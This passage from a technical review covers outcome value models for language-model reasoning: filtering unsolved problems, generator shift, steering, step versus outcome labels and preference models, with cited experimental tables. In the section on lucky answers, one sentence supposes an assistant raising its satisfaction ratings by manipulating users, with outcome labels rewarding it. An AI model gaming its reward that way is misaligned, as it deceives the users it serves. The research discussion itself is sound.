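Wang and colleagues dropped only the problems with 56 failures in 56 attempts. They wanted to remove unanswerable questions that earlier checks had missed and problems too hard for the generator to provide a useful signal. Shum and colleagues dropped software tasks that no attempt had solved, and they attribute those failures mostly to unfair tests or vague descriptions. Labels alone can't separate a faulty problem from a hard one, because both are likely to produce a run of failures.

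Filtering also changes the probabilities. If engineers sample n rollouts per problem and drop those with no success, a problem with success rate p that stays in the set has an expected rate of

p / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

With p = 2% and 16 rollouts, the remaining problems appear to have a success rate of 7.2%. With 56 rollouts, the apparent rate is 3.0%, so the inflation is much smaller in a set like Wang and colleagues'. The inflation is greatest for the hardest problems, so multiplying the odds by a single factor can't correct it. The network is also never trained on problems the model can't solve, so it will probably score attempts at them too highly.

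Dropping one-sided problems does little harm for best-of-N, because selection can't help when all attempts have the same outcome. But a system that decides when to give up on a problem needs low scores on hopeless ones, so its training set should include valid but unsolved problems. Shi and Jin's result is weaker evidence against keeping them in that case, because they trained their model with a reward for verdicts rather than a loss on probabilities. Engineers can train with and without these problems and compare the within-problem AUC.

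### Getting more successes

The remedies so far use only existing labels. If those labels include too few successes to train the network well, it needs new successes, and collecting 200 of them at a 2% success rate takes about 10,000 rollouts.

The most attractive way to get more successes with little compute is to have the generator continue partial solutions written by a stronger model. Suppose the generator succeeds 2% of the time from the prompt but 30% of the time from the middle of a stronger model's solution. A hundred continuations from such midpoints then give about 30 successes instead of two. The labels need no odds correction, because the generator wrote every ending and 30% is its actual chance of success from there. Wang and colleagues used this method to build their training set. The stronger model's complete solutions would not work, because their labels describe that model's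 chance of success.

With this method, a network may learn that text in the stronger model's style tends to succeed, which doesn't help it compare two attempts by the generator. The training data may also contain too few of the prefixes that the generator writes on its own. Including starts written by the generator, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces both risks.

Engineers could also have a language model write artificial successes. Tyagi and Heimersheim used GPT-4o mini to invent more spam emails from up to ten real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised the average AUC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the classifiers worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the invented emails. Artificial examples are riskier for a value model, because an invented success is not a rollout from the generator and so provides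 no evidence about how often the generator succeeds.

Another option is to start with easier problems. At a success rate of 30%, 200 successes take fewer than 700 rollouts. The network can first learn from these successes what good work looks like, then train on the hard problems, where most attempts fail. None of the experiments described here tests this order of training for an outcome value model. Yang and colleagues instead trained their verifier only on harder cases, those with an accuracy below 60%, to make it attend to correct answers that are in the minority.

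Problems can also be too easy. At a success rate of 98%, failures are scarce, so the training data contain few of the mistakes the network must learn to reject. Lightman and colleagues found that on the easiest fifth of their test problems, their outcome-trained scorer became slightly less accurate at choosing a solution as the number of candidates grew. Problems that the generator solves between a fifth and four fifths of the time provide plenty of both labels. But a model trained on them will give scores that are too high for problems with a 2% success rate, so the last stage of training, or at least the final adjustment of the scores, should use attempts at the hard problems, with passes and failures in their natural proportions.

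## When the generator or the task changes

A value model learns how often one generator succeeds from each prefix, using that generator's rollouts on a particular set of problems. Its scores can become inaccurate when engineers switch generators or users submit new kinds of problems. They can also become inaccurate when neither changes, because steering produces text that the generator would rarely write by itself.

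### The same text in another generator's hands

A new generator writes different text, and it also has a different chance of finishing the same text correctly. The second effect can reverse the order of two prefixes. Take steps A and B from the earlier example, and suppose a stronger generator chooses between them just as often as the original one did:

| First step | Chosen by both generators | Success, original generator | Success, stronger generator |
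|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 5% | 90% |
| B | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Either | 100% | 16% | 86% |

The stronger generator succeeds more often than the original after either step, but A is now the better choice. A value model trained on the original generator still scores A at 0.05 and B at 0.60. If engineers weight the stronger generator's step probabilities by those scores, it chooses B 75% of the time and its success rate falls from 86% to 75%. Always taking the higher-scoring step lowers the success rate to 70%. Weighting by the correct values would have raised it slightly, to 87%.

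The order stays the same if the new generator improves more evenly. Suppose its odds of success are six times the original generator's after either step. The true values are then 0.24 for A and 0.90 for B, so the old scores correctly favour B but are too low. A rule that abandons attempts scoring below 0.1 would reject every attempt that starts with A, although about a quarter of them would succeed. In this case, adding the same number to the log odds of every score corrects them all.

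The generator matters less when the network scores finished attempts, because nothing remains to be written. Whether an answer is correct doesn't depend on which model wrote it, so a network that checks the work should transfer well to a new generator. A network that relies on rough cues may still give the wrong probabilities, since attempts with the same cues may be right more often when a stronger generator wrote them.

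There is some evidence that scorers of finished answers do transfer between language models. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter network trained on the records of several language models predicted the correctness of individual models' answers better than networks trained on each model separately. It also worked for two models left out of its training. But the tests used general-knowledge questions, and judging answers to these is a different task from predicting whether a half-written proof will turn out correct.

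*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that leading process reward models often overestimate the generator's chance of success from an unfinished attempt. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) tested one such reward model on six generators. Recalibration helped most for the weakest generators, particularly a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on AIME problems. We would expect this pattern if the reward model rates a promising start highly but the generator can't finish it.

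### From a small generator to larger ones

Wang and colleagues trained their value model on continuations from a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, then used it to steer two larger models from the same family. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on their four competitions.

| Generator | Attempts per problem | Single attempt | Plain majority vote | Steering and weighted vote | Gain over plain vote |
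|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 19.4 | 39.7 | 45.7 | 6.0 |
| 7B | 128 | 38.2 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 5.9 |
| 14B | 64 | 49.8 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 1.4 |

The 7B generator's gain is about seven of the 120 problems, with improvements on all four contests. The 14B generator's gain is fewer than two problems. Accuracy with the 14B generator rose by 6.1 points on two contests and 1.0 on a third, but fell from 67.0% to 59.6% on AIME 2025.

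These results support reusing a value model on a moderately stronger relative of its generator, which is useful because rollouts from a small model take less computation. They don't show why the benefit shrank at 14B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model's reasoning may differ too much from the value model's training data. But some of the training prefixes came from the 14B model, although the small model generated all the continuations. The text was therefore not entirely new, and part of the problem may be that the two generators have different chances of success from the same point. The larger generators also had fewer attempts per problem, which could have affected the gain.

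The researchers did not report an unsteered weighted vote for the larger generators, so the gains there may come partly or wholly from ranking the finished attempts. They also did not train a value model on the larger generators' own continuations, so the accuracy lost in the transfer is unknown. Because all the models came from one family, the experiment provides little evidence about switching to a generator from another developer.

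Wang and colleagues also trained the small generator further by reinforcement learning and steered it with the old value model. Steering again beat both plain and weighted voting. This was a fairly easy test, because the extra training used the same pool of problems as the value model and penalized drifting from the original generator. Still, it shows that a value model can remain useful after its generator changes.

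After updating a generator, engineers can sample a few hundred new rollouts and compare the existing value model's scores with the pass/fail labels. If the within-problem AUC is still high but the probabilities are inaccurate, recalibration may be enough for ranking finished attempts. To use the scores for steering generation, they should also sample several continuations from each of several prefixes, because the order of unfinished attempts can change even when the scores of finished ones remain accurate.

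### New kinds of problem

A value model can do little better than chance on a new subject. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested scorers that judge translations of ordinary sentences into formal logic. The outcome-trained scorer had an AUC of 0.762 on data like its training data, but between 0.509 and 0.577 on six collections written in other formal styles. This is a harsh test because the wrong translations in the public collections were made by artificially altering reference translations, so both the formal style and the source of the errors may have differed from the training data.

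A value model's design can affect how accurate it stays when the task changes. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a network that outputs a number directly with a critic that generates text. The generative critic's squared error was only modestly lower on problems like those in training, but it was less than half the other network's on the harder AIME 2024 problems.

Recalibration can't fix a value model whose AUC is near 0.5, because it changes the predicted probabilities without improving how they rank attempts. The model needs labelled attempts at the new kind of problem. The same generator can produce these attempts, but labelling them requires a checker that works on the new task.

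### The change that steering causes

Steering changes the mix of prefixes that the value model scores. In the original A/B example, ideal steering raises the share of attempts that start with B from 20% to 75%. If an attempt offered five such choices in a row, 24% of steered attempts would take the better step every time, compared with only 0.03% of ordinary rollouts. A training set of 10,000 ordinary rollouts would therefore contain about three examples of that path.

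Steering also changes how often a prefix leads to success. In the earlier example, prefix C succeeds 30% of the time with or without steering, while prefix D succeeds 20% of the time without steering and 80% with it. A value model trained on ordinary rollouts ranks C above D, which is wrong under steering, and more ordinary rollouts would only reinforce that ranking.

#### Retraining on steered rollouts

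The direct remedy is to collect rollouts from the steered generator and train again. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, used this procedure:

1. Sample four responses to each prompt from the frozen generator.
2. Score each finished response and train a value model to predict that score from every prefix.
3. Use the value model to steer the generator, and sample new responses.
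4. Score these responses, train the value model on them, and repeat if further rounds still help.

The scores came from a reward model (a network trained on people's preferences between responses), not from a pass/fail checker. The procedure would work the same way with outcome labels, but this experiment does not test that.

On conversations from a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the steered responses' average reward was about 2.8 after one round of training and 3.1 after two, but a third round raised it only to 3.15. On summaries of Reddit posts, the second round added just 0.05, to reach 4.3. Some of the gain could come from the extra data, although increasing the ordinary samples from four to five per prompt made little difference. GPT-4 preferred the fully trained system's conversational responses to the unsteered generator's 77.5% of the time, so the improvement was not limited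 to the reward model's scores.

Liu and colleagues also tested a value model across Llama generators of different sizes. They trained it on outputs from a 3-billion-parameter generator. Steering with it raised the average reward by 11.5 points for a 1B generator, 11.8 for the 3B one and 12.8 for an 8B one. Unlike in the mathematics experiments, the benefit did not shrink as the generator got larger. One possible reason is that producing a preferred style of response depends less on which model continues the text than solving a hard problem does.

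#### Keeping the value model from every round

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Frozen LLMs by Reinforcement Learning*, present a related method called Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize. It trains a new value model in each round and keeps all the earlier ones. The ideal probability of the next step a after prefix s is proportional to

π(a|s) exp(Σ Vᵢ(s + a)/βᵢ)

where π is the frozen generator, Vᵢ is the value model from round i, and a larger βᵢ gives that model less influence. The sum is necessary because each value model describes the generator as steered by all the previous ones, and so supplies the next improvement on top of theirs.

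The example with C and D shows how a later round can correct an earlier one. The first value model gives C 0.3 and D 0.2, so C leads. If the second model learns the values under steering, it gives C 0.3 and D 0.8. Adding the two models' values with equal weights gives C 0.6 and D 1.0, so D leads. This correction requires some steered rollouts to pass through D. If the search always drops D, the second model has no outcomes from D to learn from.

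In practice the system samples several blocks, keeps those with the highest weighted totals, and uses a reward model to choose among the finished responses. Zhang and colleagues tested it with 7-billion-parameter value models on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with its own. The win rate, corrected for length, rose from 30.7% to 43.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 43.1% to 49.8% for Llama 3 70B. The gain kept growing in later rounds.

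Zhang and colleagues also found that the first round's value model did relatively poorly when the search considered more candidates, and that later rounds corrected this. They attribute the poor performance to limited training data. It also fits the distribution problem, since a larger search reaches text that is rarer in ordinary rollouts.

The method provably approaches the best possible policy as the rounds and samples increase, if the frozen generator already assigns enough probability to the text this policy would write. Retraining cannot supply a solution that the generator almost never proposes. Each round also adds a network that must read every candidate, though two or three rounds were usually enough.

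The checker would assign pass/fail labels to steered rollouts just as it does to ordinary ones. Engineers would then have to keep both the generator and the steering settings fixed, because the new labels depend on both. If they later turned steering off, the value model would still score a prefix such as D at 0.8, but the prefix's real chance of success would fall back to 0.2.

### Giving the value model a record of past results

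A value model can receive information about the generator as input instead of storing it in its weights through retraining. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reads 256 problems the generator has attempted, each marked as a success or failure, and predicts the generator's chance of success on a new problem. When the generator changes, the user replaces these examples with the new generator's results and does not retrain the value model.

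A frozen language model first turns each problem into a list of numbers, which a small trained network condenses. TabPFN, a frozen predictor designed to learn from labelled rows in a table, then compares the new problem with the 256 old ones. To train the system, the researchers saved about 247 versions of each of three generators during reinforcement learning, and estimated success rates from ten rollouts per problem.

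The record offers an easy shortcut. If it contains mostly successes, the network can predict success on every new problem and lower its loss without reading any of them. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a ranking loss for pairs of problems with the same record, one solved and one failed:

L = −log σ(s₁ − s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the raw scores of the solved and failed problem. Anything that the record adds to both scores cancels out, so only the difference between the problems can reduce this loss. They combined it with cross-entropy, which keeps the scores usable as probabilities. In their tests, the AUC was 0.705 with both losses, 0.686 with cross-entropy alone and 0.578 with the ranking loss alone.

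The main baseline was an ordinary value network that the team kept training alongside the generator. Here "AUC" measures how well each method separates problems that a given version of the generator usually solves from those it usually fails. "Version accuracy" is how often the method correctly predicts which of two versions does better on the same problem. None of the test problems appeared in training.

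| Generator | AUC: ordinary | AUC: V0 | Version accuracy: ordinary | Version accuracy: V0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.560 | 0.710 | 46.7% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.512 | 0.689 | 30.4% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.527 | 0.693 | 50.7% | 84.0% |

V0 tracked changes in the generator much better than it separated easy problems from hard ones. In an easier test that could include problems from earlier in training, V0's AUC was 0.88 to 0.91 and the ordinary network's was 0.83 to 0.90. Much of the ordinary network's apparent predictive ability therefore came from memorizing particular problems.

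V0 scores only the prompt, so it estimates p and cannot rank two attempts at one problem or guide an unfinished one. It can help decide how many rollouts to give a problem or which of several generators should attempt it. A follow-up, *V0.5* (2026), combines V0's prediction with a few rollouts during reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues plan to extend the method to individual tokens, but a record of which problems a generator solved or failed may not be enough for that, because it doesn't show how well the generator recovers from a particular mistake.

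### A frozen value model while the generator learns

Some engineers deliberately keep the value model fixed while the generator changes. In *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3 generators by reinforcement learning, using a frozen value model that Wang's team had trained. That value model had learned from a different generator, and the Qwen3 generators changed at every training step.

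For each problem, the generator wrote three attempts without search and three with it. At up to ten points in a searched attempt, the generator proposed four continuations, and the system used the value model to look a little further ahead and choose one. The checker then labelled all six finished attempts, and training made the generator more likely to produce the more successful ones. An additional loss trained the generator to imitate searched passages that the value model rated as improvements. After training, the generator worked without search.

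| Generator | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With value-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.2% | 25.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 19.0% | 36.8% | 40.0% |

These are average accuracies on four mathematics benchmarks, from one training run per method. For the 4B generator, search took 161 processor-hours and ordinary training took 51, so the comparison doesn't show what ordinary training could have achieved with the same computation. In a separate comparison, the imitation loss accounted for only 0.7 points of the 4B result.

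The checker limits the harm from outdated scores during search, because a bad choice usually produces an attempt that the checker rejects. The imitation loss lacks this protection because it also applies to passages from failed attempts, so a wrong score can train the generator directly on a bad step.

Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much the search can lower the success rate. If every score is within ε of the current generator's true value, one choice can lower the success rate by at most 2ε, because the system may overrate the chosen continuation by ε and underrate a better one by ε. Over K choices, the maximum drop is 2Kε. For ten choices and an error of 0.05, that is 100 percentage points, so the bound is useful only if the scores are very accurate.

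Near the end of training, the team checked the value model's rankings on 35 problems. For the 1.7B generator, the rank correlation between scores and outcomes was 0.24, and picking the top-scoring candidate raised the success rate by 3.9 points. For the 4B generator, the correlation was 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero, and picking the top-scoring candidate brought no gain. Without the same measurement from the start of training, we can't tell whether the rankings had become outdated or were weak from the beginning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen value model can misrank steps as the generator improves, and suggest monitoring its rankings to decide when to retrain it.

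## Comparison with scorers trained on step labels

A process reward model learns from a label for each step of an attempt, whereas an outcome value model learns from one label for the whole attempt. Step labels take more work to collect, and experiments have had mixed results on whether they produce a better scorer. The results differ partly because some step labels record whether the work so far is correct, while others record how likely it is to end in success.

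### Where step labels come from

Engineers can get step labels from people, from a stronger language model or from extra rollouts.

Lightman and colleagues had people read solutions line by line and mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first negative one. The labellers knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one approach. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues asked people only to find the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it was false, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the answer. The second condition depends on what the solver would have to do later, so even human labels can carry some information about value.

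A language model can also label steps. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 mark each step of GSM8K solutions as correct, incorrect or unnecessary. On a sample of 116 solutions, GPT-4 agreed with three human graders 86% to 87% of the time, compared with 88% to 91% among the graders themselves.

The third method needs no judge of individual steps. At the end of each step, the generator writes k continuations and the checker labels their final answers. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes two ways to turn the results into a label for the step. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and a hard label is 1 if any of them succeeds.

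On average, a soft label equals the value of its prefix, so a network trained on soft labels has the same target as an outcome value model. Soft labels are less noisy than outcome labels but require generating more text. If the true value is 0.5, a soft label from eight continuations is typically off by 18 percentage points, and a single outcome label by 50. Generating eight continuations after each of the first nine steps of a ten-step attempt takes about as much text as 36 complete attempts, which would supply outcome labels for all their own prefixes.

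Hard labels change the target. The chance that at least one of k continuations succeeds is

1 − (1 − V)^k

With k = 8, the values of steps A and B in the earlier example change from 0.05 and 0.60 to 0.34 and 0.999. The order stays the same, but every value above 0.4 becomes at least 0.98, so good prefixes become hard to tell apart. Steering in proportion to these scores would choose B 43% of the time, compared with 75% using the original values, and the success rate would be 28% instead of 46%.

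### Scoring the change in value

A step can also get a score for how much it changes the chance of success. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the advantage:

A(s, a) = V(s + a) − V(s)

In the example, step A has an advantage of −0.11 and step B has an advantage of +0.44. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues trained their scorers to predict a step's advantage.

Advantage and value rank candidates that continue the same prefix in the same order, because V(s) is the same for all of them. The rankings can differ when the prefixes differ. A step that raises the value from 0.1 to 0.3 has a larger advantage than one that raises it from 0.60 to 0.65, but the second attempt is more than twice as likely to succeed. A search choosing between them should normally compare values.

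Advantages are safer than values as rewards for training a generator. Suppose an attempt takes step B and succeeds on the next step. Its values after each step add up to 0.60 + 1 = 1.60. Another attempt takes step B, writes nine more steps that leave the value at 0.60, and then fails. Its values add up to 6.0, so rewarding values would train the generator to add steps that make no progress. Advantages always add up to the outcome label minus p, so the first attempt gets 0.84 and the second gets −0.16.

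*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that rewarding each step with its advantage leaves the best policy unchanged, whichever policy writes the continuations used to measure that advantage. Rewarding each step with the value after it can lead to a worse policy, and the paper constructs a case in which the loss is at least a third of the maximum reward.

*AutoPSV* (2024) uses changes in value to make step labels without extra rollouts. It trains a verifier on outcome labels, then finds the first step where the verifier's score drops by more than a set fraction. It labels that step as the first error and uses these labels to train a second scorer. The method takes little compute, but the score changes it relies on may be mostly noise. In the experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues described earlier, standard value networks predicted whether the true value had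 risen or fallen barely better than guessing. A threshold that catches only large drops should give more reliable labels.

### Whether step labels teach more

#### Finding the error

When an attempt fails, a pass/fail label shows that something went wrong but not where. Lightman and colleagues argue that this matters most on hard problems, where nearly every attempt contains an error and another "fail" label adds little information. At a 2% success rate, an outcome label carries about 0.14 bits of information on average. Learning which of ten steps contains the first error can add up to 3.3 bits.

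A network can recover some of this information by learning which mistakes are more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. Uesato and colleagues found evidence of this in school mathematics, where their outcome-trained scorer agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. The result was similar for the final step alone, so it does not occur only because early steps precede the mistake. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the network than working out the answer.

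Jia and colleagues studied the same question mathematically. In their setting, each step earns a hidden reward and the learner sees only the total. The learner looks for step rewards whose totals match the observed ones, then uses them to predict how well some policy would do. Up to a constant factor, the error of that prediction is at most

H^(3/2) √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of attempts, |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest factor by which the policy is more likely than the data's generator to reach a given situation and take a given step there.

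They conclude that outcome labels are no harder to learn from than step labels, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps in an attempt. Those factors can be large. The number of attempts that guarantees a given error grows with the cube of the horizon, so going from one step to ten multiplies it by 1,000. This is an upper limit, and real tasks may need far fewer attempts.

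Coverage is a bigger obstacle for language models. Each situation includes all the text so far, so C compares the probabilities of whole attempts. If a policy is twice as likely as the original generator to write each of 20 steps in some attempt, C is at least 2^20, or about a million. The problem is milder for best-of-N, which makes no attempt more than N times as likely, so C is at most N.

The equivalence also holds only for previously collected data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the two kinds of feedback can differ fundamentally when a learner has to explore. Its example is a problem that is easy to solve with a reward after every step. A value model trained on rollouts from a frozen generator does not explore, so Jia's result is more relevant to it. Neither result settles the practical question, because the step rewards in both proofs add up to the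 outcome, unlike a person's judgements of whether each step is correct.

#### Lucky answers

An attempt that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning is labelled a pass under outcome labels, while accurate judgements of each step would mark the faulty steps as wrong. Step labels estimated from rollouts have the same problem as outcome labels, because a continuation that reaches the right answer by luck counts as a success.

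The size of this advantage depends on how often bad reasoning reaches a correct answer. Uesato and colleagues had people check the reasoning behind correct final answers, using 200 problems for each method. They found errors in 11.4% of the solutions chosen by majority vote, 4.4% of those chosen with an outcome-trained scorer and 3.5% of those chosen with a step-trained one. The rates for the two scorers are too close to tell which is better. If both graders had to see an error, the rates were 0.6% for the outcome-trained scorer and 0.5% for the step-trained one. If one grader was enough, they were 8.3% and 6.5%.

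The researchers expect a larger difference outside mathematics, where bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant might raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users, and outcome labels would then favour the manipulation.

Rejecting attempts that reach a correct answer through wrong intermediate steps can lower final-answer accuracy. When Yu and colleagues ranked 100 finished attempts at Game of 24, their outcome-trained scorer picked a correct one 95.3% of the time, against 93.3% for scorers trained on step labels. They found that some attempts had reached correct answers through wrong steps, and that the step-trained scorers tended to reject these.

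#### Fewer attempts, more labels

Step labels get more out of each attempt, but each attempt then needs several labels. Yu and colleagues counted the annotations for 100 attempts at each problem in their training sets:

| Task | Attempts | Annotations for outcome labels | Annotations for step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 90,000 | 90,000 | 360,914 |
| GSM8K | 747,300 | 7,473 | 2,619,923 |

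For Game of 24, the ratio is four, the average number of steps in an attempt. For GSM8K it is 350, because one reference answer per problem is enough to label all 100 attempts automatically, while a person has to judge every intermediate step.

These counts overstate the difference in cost when a program or a language model does the judging. In Game of 24, a program can check the arithmetic and list every possible solution, so step labels cost almost nothing. When experts do the grading, the ratio is a reasonable estimate of the extra work. If sampling is the main expense, as with long agent sessions, paying for more labels per attempt may be worthwhile.

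### What the experiments found

#### School mathematics

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison, on GSM8K. A fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter generator wrote 96 attempts per problem, and the system chose an answer by a vote weighted by the scorer's scores. The chosen answer was wrong on 14.8% of problems with the outcome-trained scorer and 14.1% with the step-trained one, compared with 22.3% for a plain majority vote. The two scorers differ by about nine of the 1,319 test problems.

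The step-trained scorer began as a copy of the outcome-trained one, which had learned from 96 attempts at each of about 7,100 problems. It was then trained on only 1,560 human-labelled solutions. Lightman and colleagues described the result as similar accuracy from less data, but the step-trained scorer had also benefited from all the outcome labels. The experiment shows that a small number of step labels added little to a scorer that had learned from many outcomes.

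Label quality mattered too. When a program produced the step labels by matching intermediate numbers, the error rate was 15.9%, slightly worse than with outcome labels.

#### Competition mathematics

Lightman and colleagues reached a different conclusion on the harder problems of MATH. Their step-trained scorer, built on GPT-4, chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, from 1,860 attempts at each. It outperformed the outcome-trained scorer at every number of attempts and every level of difficulty, and its lead grew with more attempts.

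A scorer trained on step labels must combine its step scores into one score for the attempt. The team multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36. Multiplying slightly penalises long solutions, but taking the lowest step score instead gave 77.6%, so the choice of rule made little difference.

The two scorers had learned from different solutions. The outcome-trained scorer had more than ten times as many, sampled at random, while the step-labelled set consisted mostly of convincing wrong answers. To separate the effect of the labels from that of the data, the team trained much smaller scorers on identical sets of solutions and varied only the labels:

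1. The large step-trained scorer labelled each step, up to the first one it judged wrong.
2. The same large scorer gave each solution a single label, 1 if it judged every step correct and 0 otherwise.
3. A program compared the final answer with the reference.

Step labels gave the best results for every size of training set. The large scorer produced both the step labels and the single labels, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of locating the error. Its single labels also gave better results than the final-answer check, which the team attributes to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the gain from step labels at about 8%.

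This is the strongest evidence that the labels themselves make a difference. However, the judge was a far larger network and step labels passed on more of its knowledge, so labels from a weaker judge might help less.

The team also tested the large scorers on science and mathematics exams released after GPT-4's training data was collected. Each scorer chose among 100 attempts per question, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

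| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome-trained | Step-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All | 234 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The step-trained scorer's overall lead of 9.1 points amounts to about 21 questions. The outcome-trained scorer did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams, which American students take for college credit, but much better on the AMC contests. The step-trained scorer beat the vote on all of these tests. The two large scorers compared here had different training sets, so some of the lead may come from the selection of convincing wrong answers.

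Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with the school-mathematics result to the small number of step labels in that study. They base this on their own small-scale experiments, where a scorer trained on a few step labels also did only as well as one trained on many outcome labels. Differences in difficulty probably contributed too.

#### Steering in Game of 24 and GSM8K

Both of those studies ranked finished attempts. Yu and colleagues instead compared labels for steering generation. They trained three scorers on the same attempts with the same settings. One learned from outcomes, one from whether each step was correct, and one from whether each step was both correct and helpful. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 2 7B with 20 paths.

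| Task | Prefixes kept | Outcome | Correct | Correct and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20 (no steering) | 65.3 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
| Game of 24 | 10 | 72.3 | 53.3 | 68.7 |
| Game of 24 | 4 | 78.7 | 24.0 | 77.7 |
| Game of 24 | 1 | 76.7 | 6.0 | 72.7 |
| GSM8K | 20 (no steering) | 65.5 | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 69.6 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| GSM8K | 1 | 55.9 | 66.8 | 67.4 |

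In Game of 24, steering the search by step correctness worked worse than not steering. Valid arithmetic often leads to a dead end in this game, so the scorer had little basis for choosing between candidates. The search discarded prefixes almost at random, which left fewer distinct attempts for the final ranking. In GSM8K, where a correct step is nearly always helpful, steering by correctness worked about as well as steering by outcomes.

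The outcome-trained scorer did poorly on GSM8K with a single prefix, but this was an exception. With 100 paths, it reached 67.8%, compared with 67.0% for the correctness-trained scorer.

The third scorer shows that step labels can support steering if they reflect what can follow a step. In Game of 24, a step got this label if it was part of some complete solution, so the label shows whether the puzzle could still be solved. A hard rollout label would become the same label with unlimited continuations. The scorer learned faster than the outcome-trained one, which caught up with more training. In GSM8K it was the best of the three, by about a point with the best settings at 100 paths. Noise in GPT-4's labels may have hurt both step-trained scorers on that task.

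#### Long reasoning

Wang and colleagues compared their outcome value model with two published process reward models on the four mathematics competitions described earlier. The 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model generated 256 attempts per problem. A plain majority vote solved 39.7% of the problems.

| Scorer | Training labels | Parameters | Weighted vote | Steering and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
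| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | A language model's judgement of each step | 7B | 39.8 | 40.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | Rollouts from each step | 7B | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| Wang's value model | Outcomes | 1.5B | 43.2 | 45.7 |

The process reward models barely improved on the vote, and steering with them added almost nothing. But Math-Shepherd, one of the two, also estimates value, so its weak result is little evidence against step labels. Wang and colleagues suspect that both models performed poorly because the text was unfamiliar. The generator's reasoning ran to thousands of tokens, and their own value model had been trained on that generator's continuations. The process reward models were more than four times as large as the value model, so size does not explain their weaker results.

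A fair test would require training a process reward model on the same long attempts, which would take a lot of computation. Suppose an attempt has 12,800 tokens in 400 lines, with each line counted as a step. Generating eight continuations from every line would produce as much text as about 1,600 complete attempts. People or language models could judge the lines instead, but they would have to decide what counts as an error when the generator tries an idea and later abandons it. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems by using random branching.

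### Choosing and combining labels

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome labels when a reliable check covers everything that matters, and step labels otherwise. An outcome value model is therefore the natural starting point for mathematics with known answers or software with thorough tests. Expert step labels are easier to justify when users will rely on the reasoning itself, as students do, or when a bad method can produce a good-looking result.

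Engineers can also train one scorer to predict both correctness and value. Pan and colleagues describe DuaShepherd, which has a separate output for each and performed better than a scorer trained on value alone. The two scores can differ. A valid opening in Game of 24 that leads to a dead end should score high on correctness and low on value, while a solution with a harmless sign error should score low on correctness and high on value. A system that needs both a correct answer and sound reasoning can use these scores to reject the dead end early and send the solution with the sign error back for repair.

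## Comparison with preference models, reasoning judges and other scorers

Most alternative scorers also learn from pass/fail labels. Preference models learn which of two attempts is better, reasoning judges write an analysis before giving a verdict, and reinforcement-learning critics learn while the generator is still changing. Majority voting and the generator's confidence need no training.

### Models trained on pairs

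A preference model learns from pairs of attempts at the same problem, one better than the other. For chat assistants, people usually pick the better response. Where a checker exists, engineers can pair successes with failures. The usual loss, called Bradley-Terry, is

L = −log σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ is the network's raw score for the success, r₂ is its raw score for the failure and σ is the sigmoid function.

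The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score on one problem doesn't change the loss, and the network may shift its scores by a different amount on each problem. A score of 2 can therefore mean near-certain success on one problem and probable failure on another.

The difference itself does have a meaning. If engineers draw a random success and a random failure from the generator's attempts at one problem, Bayes' rule shows that the loss is lowest when

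r(x) − r(x′) = log [V(x)/(1 − V(x))] − log [V(x′)/(1 − V(x′))]

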